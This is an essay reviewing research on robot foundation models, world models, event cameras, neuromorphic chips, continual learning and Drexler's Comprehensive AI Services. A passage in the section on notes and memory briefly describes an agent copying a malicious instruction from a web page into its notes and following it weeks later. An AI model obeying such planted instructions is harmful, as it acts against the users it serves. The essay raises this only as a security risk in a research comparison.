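Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration of more than 30 laboratories, pooled over a million recordings from 22 types of robot to test whether data from one robot could improve another's performance. In one experiment, a Google robot attempted skills that appeared in the recordings of a smaller arm called WidowX but not in its own. The RT-2 model controlling it managed 27.3% of them when trained without the pooled data and 75.8% when trained with it. The score fell to 42.8% when the researchers removed the main set of WidowX recordings from the pool,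 which showed that those recordings had helped the Google robot.

π0.7 extended this to a harder skill. Physical Intelligence had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light, two-armed robots. Ai and colleagues then asked the model to fold shirts on a pair of UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier industrial machines, and for which they had collected no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. They gave the same task to ten of the company's most experienced operators, who steer robots by remote control and averaged 375 hours of practice. None had folded a shirt with these arms before, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model also changed its technique. Operators of the small robots usually tilt the gripper to trap the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 lowered the larger arm's gripper straight down, which suits that arm better.

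The comparison with people is fair only for first attempts, because operators would presumably improve within an afternoon, while the model's weights do not change as it works. The result is still strong evidence of transfer between robots, because copying the recorded movements exactly would not have worked on an arm of a different shape.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether this sort of generalisation depends more on the variety of the training data or on the amount. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of recordings that covered the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both datasets were the same size. On short tasks for which the company had collected no data, the version without the varied recordings did much worse, while the other stayed close to the full model. Training on more varied tasks therefore seems to have made the model more general within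 the handling of objects.

Google's claims are larger but harder to assess. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced motion transfer, a technique for sharing skills between robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) reports that a version small enough to run on the robot itself also uses motion transfer and can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The main model can also control an entire humanoid, which walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it on a low shelf. However, the announcement gives no success rates and does not say how many examples a model not trained on other robots would need. The on-device version was at first available only to selected testers, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026).

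π0.7 still relies heavily on language for longer tasks. It fails when simply told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but succeeds far more often when a person coaches it through the steps with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a second model to give those instructions, using only the words from the coaching sessions, and the robot did roughly as well without the person. It gained the new skill entirely by recombining movements it had already learned, guided by the instructions.

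### Predicting what will happen next

World models give robots another source of knowledge, and π0.7 uses one. A separate network with 14 billion weights generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for example with the fridge door open and the gripper on its handle, and the robot tries to make the scene match that image. This network started out as BAGEL, an image generator from ByteDance.

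In one test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although its training recordings showed only the opposite. Earlier models struggled, and adding the predicted pictures to π0.7 was critical for success. This looks like a small example of what the convergence view predicts, because a robot company combined a language model from Google with BAGEL, an image generator that ByteDance had not made for robots. It is weaker evidence against the one-method view, because earlier robot models had not been through several large increases in size and data, and a much bigger one might have succeeded without the pictures. BAGEL is also a transformer, trained on similar material from the web.

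Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which comes from the line of work LeCun started there, relies on prediction throughout. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video to predict missing parts of a video as an abstract summary rather than as individual pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta then added a second network, trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, that predicts how a robot's action will change the summary. The system chooses an action by predicting the results of many and selecting the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. On robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that outputs actions directly, managed 15% and 10%.

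The robot used what it had learned from watching video to act, even though the video contained no robot commands. People helped by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the goal. The system also took about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is much too slow to catch a falling object.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used prediction differently in Dreamer 4 (2025). They trained a world model on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, then had an agent practise by reinforcement learning inside that model instead of in the game. When tested in the real game, the agent found diamonds in only 0.7% of attempts, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They also found that agents copying human players did better when they started from the world model than when they started from Gemma 3, the language and vision model inside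 π0.7. For this game, at least, learning to predict video was better preparation than learning from text and pictures.

It is hard to say how much any of these systems understands. Fellous and colleagues recommend that agents build their world models by observing the consequences of their own actions, but concede that nobody yet knows how to check properly whether the resulting model is robust. For example, a system that predicts a cup's path correctly in every test can still get it wrong when the cup is full.

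### From action back to reasoning

Very few experiments have tested whether acting improves reasoning, and those that come closest do not find that it does. The earliest figures are from PaLM-E, whose 12-billion-weight version lost 87.3% of its performance at generating language after training on images and robot tasks. The largest version, with 562 billion weights, lost only 3.9%. The loss shrank with size, as the equation for mixed data would suggest, but even the largest model did not get better at language.

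Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) gives a similar result with a more recent model. Its builders trained a Gemini model to play three-dimensional video games with a keyboard and mouse. The agent came much closer to human players than its predecessor, including in games it had never seen. Its builders also report that it kept the original model's core reasoning abilities, which is an achievement because models often lose old abilities when they are trained on new tasks. But if acting in a world were the missing ingredient of general intelligence, one might hope that months' worth of it would improve the model's reasoning rather than just preserve it.

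π0.7 is designed to avoid this kind of damage. The action expert can read everything in the larger transformer, but the corrections made while training the expert do not change the transformer. The transformer instead learns about movement by predicting a simplified code for the robot's commands, which is a steadier way to train it. Experience of action therefore still shapes the part of the system that handles language. But Ai and colleagues scored only what robots did in their five groups of experiments, and did not test whether the transformer became better at a physics problem.

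Google sells a separate reasoning model for robots, which Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call a high-level brain. It talks to people and plans a job, then leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an earlier version, ER 1.6, as a specialist in spatial reasoning, planning and judging whether a task has succeeded, and reports that it was significantly better than Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model. This doesn't show that action contributed to the improvement, because the comparison is between two finished products and the improvement could come entirely from extra labelled pictures and questions about space.

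Outside testers found no such benefit. In Butter-Bench (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real workplaces, put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and asked them to help deliver butter. The robot's movements were simple, so the test mainly measured planning and judgement. For example, a model had to work out which package probably contained the butter, notice that the person who asked for it had moved, and wait until they had taken it. People averaged 95%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%. A Gemini model with special training in embodied reasoning did no better than the general models. The two Gemini models may have differed in other ways, such as size, and newer models would probably score higher. Even so, this is the kind of task where training in embodied reasoning should be most likely to help.

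A proper test would start with two identical copies of one model. One copy would train on a robot's camera images together with the commands sent to the robot. The other would train on the same images for the same time, without the commands. Researchers would then give both copies problems that don't involve robots, such as planning a route from a written description or predicting which way a stack of boxes will fall. If the first copy did better, information about action would have added something that the images alone could not provide.

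A stricter version would let one copy choose its own actions while another only received the recordings. Richard Held and Alan Hein did something like this with kittens in 1963. They put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked later placed their paws correctly and avoided a visible drop, but those that had been carried did not. Choosing their own movements mattered for learning to guide them by sight. However, paw placement is very different from general reasoning, and the carried kittens recovered within days of being allowed to walk freely.

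These experiments do not refute the claim that a body is necessary. Present robots have had far less experience than a child, mostly through cameras, and their builders usually start from a model that has already learned from text. A system that learned through a body from the start might turn out differently. For now, the case for bodies rests on arguments about people and animals, because the robot experiments support only the claim that earlier learning can transfer into action.

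### How often robots succeed at household work

According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks it has seen in training, including making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a new robot, it usually succeeds in 60 to 80% of attempts. They admit that "new" is hard to define, because the dataset is so large that it may contain a related skill under another label. They also chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves.

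Small failure rates add up over a job with several steps, as they do in long computer tasks. A robot that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish a five-step job only about a third of the time. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, shows the effect of longer jobs. Many of the tasks took several minutes, and the winning entry scored about 26%, even with credit for partly finished work. The winning team built its entry on π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model.

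Wang and Sun grade robots on five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. A level 1 robot does one kind of task, and a level 2 robot can divide an instruction into steps but only within a fixed set of skills. A level 3 robot can handle substantially different kinds of task and adapt as conditions change, and a level 5 robot can do almost anything a household needs. In May 2025 they placed the field between levels 1 and 2. They objected that π0.5 had learned to cope with new rooms more than with new tasks. π0.7 partly overcomes this limitation, because it can wipe headphones, spin a desk fan and scoop rice without training data for those tasks. But Wang and Sun also expect a level 3 robot to have a full range of senses, and Ai and colleagues describe only camera images and joint positions as inputs, with no hearing or touch.

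Commercial robots have further to go. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) observed that developers can build an app that understands language by connecting to an existing model, but that nothing similar existed for robots. By October, the company had opened an early version of such a service, through which customers can upload their own data and adapt the models to their machines. A truly general robot model would not need customers to do this. Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, who designs brain-inspired sensors, asks in his statement for Fellous and colleagues why the most capable robot a household can buy is still a rather dumb vacuum cleaner, decades after the first robots.

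### Cameras that report only changes

One possible answer is that robots have poor senses, and event cameras could improve their sight. Each pixel of an event camera remembers the brightness at its last report, and reports again only when the logarithm of the brightness has changed by more than a threshold:

|log(brightness now) − log(brightness at last report)| > threshold

The report contains the pixel's position, the time and whether the brightness rose or fell. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 0.2, a pixel behaves like this:

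| Brightness goes from | to | Change in logarithm | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 0.10 | None |
| 100 | 200 | 0.69 | 3, "brighter" |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.69 | 3, "brighter" |
| 200 | 100 | −0.69 | 3, "darker" |

In the second row, the pixel sends a report each time the brightness passes roughly 122, 149 and 182. The third row produces the same number of reports because a logarithm measures relative change, so a doubling counts equally in dim and bright light. A still scene produces almost no data, while a moving edge produces reports within microseconds.

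Daniel Gehrig and Davide Scaramuzza of the University of Zurich tested the benefit for driving in "Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras" (2024). A car camera that takes 20 pictures a second leaves 50 milliseconds between them, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 cm. Gehrig and Scaramuzza added an event camera to fill the gaps. One network processed the ordinary pictures, and a second updated the results whenever the event camera sent new reports, recalculating only the parts they affected. The combination detected objects as quickly as a camera taking 5,000 pictures a second, a rate at which the car would travel less than 3 mm between pictures. It produced only as much data as a camera taking 45 pictures a second, and it was no less accurate.

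This large gain in speed could save a pedestrian's life, but it doesn't make the system more general, because the system recognises the same kinds of object as before, only sooner. Karabatis's attempt to recover sound from a vibrating sheet comes nearer to giving a machine a new ability, since an ordinary camera is too slow to capture such vibrations. But while it would widen the machine's range of abilities, nobody has shown that it helps with anything else.

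In her statement for Fellous and colleagues, Fermüller complains that most current work uses these sensors badly, converting the camera's output into a form that conventional vision software can use. This may be one reason why neuromorphic engineering has stayed with the relatively low-level tasks she describes. Animals often act directly on motion. For example, the time until an approaching object arrives is roughly the size of its image divided by how fast the image is growing. If the image is 10 pixels wide and growing by 2 pixels a second, the object will arrive in about five seconds, whatever its real size and distance. She reports that such cues are enough for passing through openings or jumping, without a three-dimensional model of the scene. They make some problems much easier, though it is difficult to see how they would help a machine decide where to go or why.

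### Chips that compute with spikes

Neuromorphic chips apply the same principle to computing. Their artificial neurons send brief signals called spikes, and a neuron that receives no spikes does almost no work. In 2024, Federico Paredes-Vallés and colleagues at Delft University of Technology flew a drone that used this approach from camera to motor command. A network of 28,800 neurons on Intel's Loihi chip estimated the drone's motion 200 times a second, using data from an event camera pointed at the ground. One more layer turned these estimates into commands that let the drone hover, land and fly sideways. The chip used 0.94 watts when idle, and running the network added only 7 to 12 thousandths of a watt.

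Elvin Hajizada and colleagues (2025) built a network that learned to recognise new objects from a few examples, with the learning taking place on the newer Loihi 2 chip. It was about as accurate as methods that store old examples and practise on them again. Each update took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules, compared with 23.2 milliseconds and 281 millijoules for the best alternative on a small graphics processor, making it 70 times faster with over 5,000 times less energy. However, conventional networks have been good at naming objects for years. Both experiments reproduce existing abilities much more efficiently.

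Memory is a serious obstacle to doing the same for a general model. Most neuromorphic chips keep their weights in SRAM, a fast kind of memory next to the circuits that use it, whereas conventional computers keep large models in DRAM, which is slower but cheaper. Fellous and colleagues give two estimates of the price difference, saying in one place that SRAM costs more than 20 times as much per bit and in another that it costs about 100 times as much. Each chip also has limited space. One Loihi 2 chip has room for about 120 million connections, so a model the size of π0.7 would need more than 40 chips even if each weight took up only one connection. Engineers have already had to link several low-memory processing cores to simulate the wiring of a fly's brain.

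The obvious remedy is to use DRAM, but this takes away some of the advantage, because DRAM works best when a computer reads long stretches of it in a predictable order, and spikes arrive unpredictably. Fellous and colleagues think updating a network layer by layer, as ordinary AI chips do, may remain the best compromise. Delbruck goes further, writing that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". He would rather build robot brains from the AI chips in smartphones, which borrow some neuromorphic ideas and are already mass-produced.

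Other researchers are more hopeful. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe neuroscience, AGI and neuromorphic computing as converging on a single research paradigm. But they list integrating spiking networks with foundation models among the field's critical challenges, so for now the convergence is mostly a plan. Jason Eshraghian, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argues in a workshop statement that promising theories of learning get lost because they do not suit graphics processors.

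If he is right, low-power spiking hardware could eventually matter for generality as well as for energy use. A household robot that can update its weights using a fraction of a millijoule could learn all day on battery power from mistakes such as dropping a cup. Whether it would get better at its job depends on whether it could learn without forgetting what it already knew, which no sensor or chip can guarantee.

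## Experiments on learning that continues after training

A neural network forgets old tasks because it uses the same weights for old and new ones. Training on a new task changes weights that an old task depends on.

A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show this. It multiplies its input by w. The input is 1 in both tasks, but the correct output is 1 in task A and 3 in task B. If error is the square of the difference between the network's output and the correct output, the error on A is (w − 1)² and the error on B is (w − 3)².

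Training on A sets w to 1. Suppose each step of training on B then halves the distance to 3, the best value for B. The weight moves to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, and ends up at 3. The error on B falls from 4 to 0, but the error on A rises from 0 to 4. Nothing keeps the weight near 1, because the training now uses only examples of B.

If the engineers keep A's examples and mix them with B's, w settles at 2, with an error of 1 on each task. Developers train foundation models roughly this way, with all the material shuffled together. Mixing old and new examples is much harder for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because it would have to store and retrain on more old material with every new task.

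### A penalty for changing important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that does not need the old examples. They called it elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and it adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ stands for all the weights, and i numbers them. L_B is the error on task B. θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on task A, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from that value. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much weight i matters to task A. Near the end of training on A, it equals the second derivative of A's error, which measures how sharply the error rises when the weight changes. λ sets how much task A counts overall, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights. The penalty acts like a spring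 pulling each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most to task A.

In the example, the second derivative of (w − 1)² is 2, so F is 2. When λ is 1, the penalty is (w − 1)², the same as the error on A. The total is lowest when w is 2, which is also the result of mixing the examples. When λ is 3, w settles at 1.5, leaving an error of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. A single weight cannot satisfy both tasks, so EWC can only set a compromise between them.

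It does much better when the network has a weight that task A does not use. Suppose a second input, with its own weight u, is 0 in task A and 1 in task B. Task A still needs w to be 1 and does not depend on u, so F is 2 for w and 0 for u. Task B now needs w and u to add up to 3.

| Stage or method | w | u | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ordinary training on B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
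| Equal penalty on both weights | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| EWC | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They made a series of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network lost its ability to do the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on changing any weight preserved more of that ability but left the network too little freedom to learn new tasks. With EWC, it learned the whole series with only a modest rise in errors.

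The researchers then trained one agent on ten Atari games in random order, returning to some later. Human-level play on a game scored 1, so the maximum total was 10. The agent learned several games with EWC, but without it the total stayed below 1 because the agent never managed to play more than one game at a time. The agent also kept a short record of recent play for each game and had a few weights reserved for each, so EWC's penalty alone may not have been enough.

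It is less clear how well EWC works over a long series of tasks, such as the thousands a household robot would need to learn. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that the original paper derived the penalty only for two tasks, and that in 2018 Ferenc Huszár questioned its use for more than two.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This is different from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned.

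Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave the clearest demonstration. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, such as cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. They tested each network only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, well-tuned networks typically did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

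In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to practise the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same kinds, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The most striking failure was in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its learning algorithm, PPO, is also widely used to train chatbots from human feedback. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt. Most of the units in its neural network had become inactive, and the network's weights had kept growing.

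Dohare and colleagues largely fixed the problem with continual backpropagation, which adds one step to ordinary backpropagation: it keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. They conclude that gradient descent, the method of small corrections behind nearly all deep learning, is not enough alone and needs a source of randomness. But in the ImageNet test, a standard penalty on large weights also let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. So the problem seems serious, but solving it may not require a fundamentally new method.

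They did not test large language models (LLMs), because a systematic study would have cost too much. An LLM may have so many spare units that it loses plasticity much more slowly, or it may have the same problem after more training. EWC and continual backpropagation could in principle be combined, because EWC protects important weights and continual backpropagation resets units that contribute little.

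### New ways to update a language model

Several methods from 2025 try to update LLMs without damaging them. Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large table of memory slots, and each input uses only a few of them. Their method, sparse memory fine-tuning, changes only the slots that new material uses much more than ordinary text does. Like EWC, it leaves important weights alone, but the design of the network determines which weights those are. They reported that the model forgot much less when it learned new facts this way than with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples).

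In Adam Zweiger and colleagues' self-adapting language models (SEAL), a model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it, and updates its weights on that material. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write the material that most improves its answers. SEAL leaves retention mostly unsolved. When the researchers had a model learn from one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

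Nested Learning, from Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, departs further from current practice. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds, with some parts changing at almost every token and others rarely. In principle, the fast parts could learn about today's events while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. The announcement emphasised language modelling and finding details in long texts, which fall short of learning a job over several months.

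Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. They attribute this to the model staying closer to its original behaviour when it learns from its own attempts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites this work for the claim that forgetting grows with the distance an update moves the model, and adds that low-rank updates, which train a small set of extra weights, move it less. Shenfeld's team trained a model on one new task and then retested it on old ones, so the finding does not show what happens over a long series of tasks.

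Making models larger may not be enough to prevent forgetting. Larger versions of the robot model PaLM-E lost less of their language ability, but *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a service for updating models after release, cites a study in which larger language models forgot more.

### Four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, mostly on one model with 8 billion weights, and found that the best method depends on what is changing. The first sequence had three unrelated tasks: using software tools, answering finance questions, and answering biology questions. The most stable method was a form of self-distillation, in which a copy of the model from the previous stage acts as a teacher and pulls the new version towards its old answers. It was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA, which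 rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved quickly on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

The second sequence consisted of three updates to Wikipedia, each with 500 changed facts. Self-distillation did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher's knowledge was outdated, and learning from it damaged knowledge that was still correct. Reinforcement learning did better, gaining an average of 1.6 points out of 100 on the changed facts without the same damage to the others. Rewriting the instructions produced the largest gains on changed facts but lowered the score on unchanged ones from 0.32 to 0.26.

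The results were almost the reverse when the models read company reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise. Share prices are a very noisy signal, and the models trained with reinforcement learning got worse at both past and future years. Those trained with self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, up from roughly 50% before training.

The last setting was an email program that required chains of steps, each dependent on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. After fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, the 8-billion-weight model completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. Without fine-tuning, it completed no chains longer than one step. With a written set of tips, a larger model's completion rate on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5%.

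These sequences are short and the main model is small, so the ranking could change with longer sequences or larger models. But the Wikipedia result seems likely to matter at any model size. A system that learns for years has to discard outdated knowledge as well as keep what is still true, and a method that only prevents forgetting doesn't help it discard anything.

### Updating very large models

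The largest test of updating weights comes from Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, and trained it further in several stages, mainly for legal, tax and news work. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The model's average score on the company's own tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5.

Chen and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim to have almost completely eliminated forgetting. Scores fell from 43.9 to 39.9 on coding, from 76.2 to 73.7 on factual accuracy and from 66.7 to 60.3 on robustness. About a third of the rise in the average comes from one test of political neutrality, where the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Still, most abilities survived or improved, including some the company had not targeted.

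The model's weights then stay fixed, so it still does not learn from its users. The experiment shows that a company can update a very large model every few months without starting from scratch. This is good evidence for the view that frequent retraining will be enough.

Updating the weights during use looks much harder. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested this on models with up to 27 billion weights. Cutting the largest model's context (the text it can refer to while answering) to about 2,000 tokens lowered its score by 47 points on a test of finding details in a longer text. Training the weights briefly on the full text recovered almost none of the loss. After one update on a new fact, the model answered questions about it no better than without the update. A person can learn a colleague's name from one introduction, and this method could not do anything comparable,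 though a more elaborate one such as sparse memory fine-tuning might do better.

### Whether notes are enough

Much of the debate about continual learning concerns whether a model needs to change its weights at all. Sutton, a co-author of the plasticity study, thinks that intelligence consists of learning from experience and that LLMs don't learn this way. In 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made a practical version of the case, comparing work with an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He argued that nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were.

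In his statement for Fellous and colleagues, Kanan argues that only continual learning lets a system build a stable model of itself and the world, and use old skills to learn new ones. Wang and Sun add that lifelong learning has no time limit, so a robot must store what it learns in its weights instead of relying on an external record. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls today's memory tools memos, because an agent that loses access to its notes is as competent as it was on its first day.

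People on the other side can reply that agents need not lose access to their notes. A context of a million tokens holds several long novels, and a search tool can fetch whatever does not fit. A user can read and correct a note, which is hardly possible with a change to billions of weights. A company can also test one fixed model and serve it to everyone, whereas a model that changes after testing creates legal and technical problems. On this view, GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories in *A Definition of AGI* reflects the model's ability without such tools, and developers can compensate with good record-keeping and a new model every few months.

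But notes can lose information and create security risks. An agent that uses 100,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token context in ten hours and then have to compress its record. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites research by Zahn and Chana in which compression lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped rules about how the agent should behave. An agent that automatically copies a malicious instruction from a web page into its notes may still follow that instruction weeks later.

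Models also tend to make their own notes less useful when they keep rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared unedited summaries of past attempts with notes that a model kept rewriting. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 18 with no memory, between 44 and 51 with the unedited summaries, and at most 23 with rewritten notes. GPT-5-Mini, however, did nearly as well with one kind of rewritten note as with its best set of unedited summaries.

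Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether leading models improve with experience. Each of their six tasks contains a hidden pattern that a model could not know in advance. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that works out these quirks early needs fewer searches later, until the database changes halfway through and some of its knowledge becomes wrong. The score compares each system with a copy of itself that starts every question afresh:

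gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it has made up 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The best system in June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 25.4% when it kept the full record of its work in context and 18.2% when it kept its own notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record and 7.8% with a notepad, though a tool that automatically stored and retrieved memories did as well as the full record. The agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback revealed them.

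So current memory tools miss most of the possible improvement, but that does not show that updating weights would do better. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights, and newer models may use their records better.

### Comparing the two directly

The comparison suggested earlier, between an agent that has only notes and a copy whose weights also change, could test which side is right. If notes are enough, the copy should perform little better even after months. Otherwise, its advantage should grow as the record outgrows the context, or as the work comes to depend on skills that are hard to put into words.

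In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran a short version of this with agents built on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. The agents worked through series of 21 to 44 related tasks without a teacher or example solutions, learning only from their own attempts and the feedback that followed. Each agent was scored on its first attempts at each task, before it had learned anything from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The table gives the percentage of these attempts that succeeded.

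| How the agent learned | Fixing code (22 tasks) | Using apps (21) | Simulated laboratory (22) | Database repairs (44) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weight updates by reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Successful attempts kept in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

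Keeping a record helped far more than updating the weights, and doing both was only slightly better than keeping a record alone. This supports people who favour record-keeping. The exception was database repairs, the longest series, where weight updates alone did about as well as a record alone. People who favour weight updates would predict this for longer jobs, but the result comes from a single database and the difference is tiny.

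Agents with a record spent less time looking things up, because they could reuse what they had found before. But in the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a single query to test it. Adding reinforcement learning brought the checking back while keeping most of the time saved. The record seems to have supplied facts about the environment, while training the weights improved the agents' working habits. If this division holds more widely, Patel's saxophone example is fair, because playing an instrument depends mostly on habits that a teacher can't write down.

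Other comparisons have produced different results. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite one in which updating weights worked better than keeping a record for following instructions in an adversarial setting. In their own experiment, a second way of updating weights, based on self-distillation, left average performance slightly below that of an agent that learned nothing. Methods of updating weights therefore differ too much to be judged as a single category.

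The experiment also measured how much old tasks helped with new ones, but it did not test whether the agents could still do the old ones. Nobody appears to have run the full version, with a leading model working for several months. Outside researchers would find it very hard to do so, because the companies that own the strongest models do not usually let others change the weights while an agent works.

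### A separate line or a feature of foundation models

Continual learning began as a separate subject. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, decades before there were chatbots to update, and much of the later work used small networks and artificial tasks. But some researchers pursued it with general intelligence in mind. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who included Hassabis, called the lack of continual learning "a key barrier" to AGI in their introduction.

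Under the counting rule used so far, most of the methods that work on language models are not separate lines of work, because they introduce no new way of learning. Developers already fine-tune in stages, use reinforcement learning from an agent's own attempts, and keep a long record in context, and these methods do the same things later or for longer. Sparse memory fine-tuning adds new parts to the network but trains them in the usual way. Nested Learning has a stronger case for being a separate line, since it changes when and how different parts of a model learn, and so does continual backpropagation, though only barely.

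For now, continual learning looks more like a feature that developers are adding to foundation models than a separate system they must attach. This favours the one-method view only weakly, because no existing method has given a model anything like an employee's ability to improve over a year. The convergence view would have much more support if the familiar methods stopped helping partway through a long job while a model with a new learning rule kept improving. Dohare and colleagues found something close to this in small networks over thousands of tasks, and a similar result in a large language model would be much stronger evidence.

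## Whether groups of specialised agents could be generally intelligent

An AI agent that cannot learn a new job can still pass it to another agent that can already do it. A large enough group of such agents might be able to do most of what people do, even though each agent could do only a small part of it.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a group of specialised agents in detail and called it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. The services are comprehensive when together they cover nearly everything people want done, including developing new services.

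Drexler, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from the way engineers develop AI. They collect data, design a network, train it, test it and release a product. They can automate these jobs one at a time with specialised tools. Each tool speeds up AI research a little, which makes the next tool easier to build. If this continued until AI systems did nearly all the research, AI would be improving AI without any single system having to rewrite itself.

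Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads knee scans. It asks a development service, which gathers scans, then trains, tests and delivers a network that can read them. The service cannot read knee scans itself, and the network can do nothing else. But a collection of services that could meet any such request would be as general as an AGI. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler said that the C in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", "does the work of the G in AGI".

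Drexler saw practical reasons to keep the development of AI systems separate from their use. A translation program does not need the skills of an AI developer. A company that makes self-driving cars can train one system on the experience of all its cars, which may cover millions of miles a day, whereas a car that learned alone would have only its own trips. Engineers can also test a finished product more thoroughly than one that keeps changing. He concluded that there would be little reason to build a self-modifying AGI agent, because AI services could already do anything useful that it could do.

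### Would an integrated agent do better?

Many critics expect a single integrated system to outperform a collection of services. In *Comments on CAIS*, a discussion of Drexler's report, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers Drexler's ideas important but doubts many of the conclusions and expects AGI to be unified. One argument for this is that people may divide work into narrow tasks only because nobody can keep a whole project in mind, and machines need not share that limit. In speech recognition, engineers once built separate models of sounds, pronunciation and word order, then found that one network trained on the whole task could do better, partly because it kept information that the separate models had discarded.

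Drexler answers that complex work has distinct parts, whatever kind of system does it. A single network that designed aircraft would still have to handle both the wings and the wiring, and engineers would find the division between those tasks harder to inspect inside the network than between two services.

Critics also point out that somebody could create an agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. A government or company that expected a decisive advantage from this would have a strong motive to try. The objection seems right, but it concerns how long the services would stay separate, and they would still have come before the agent.

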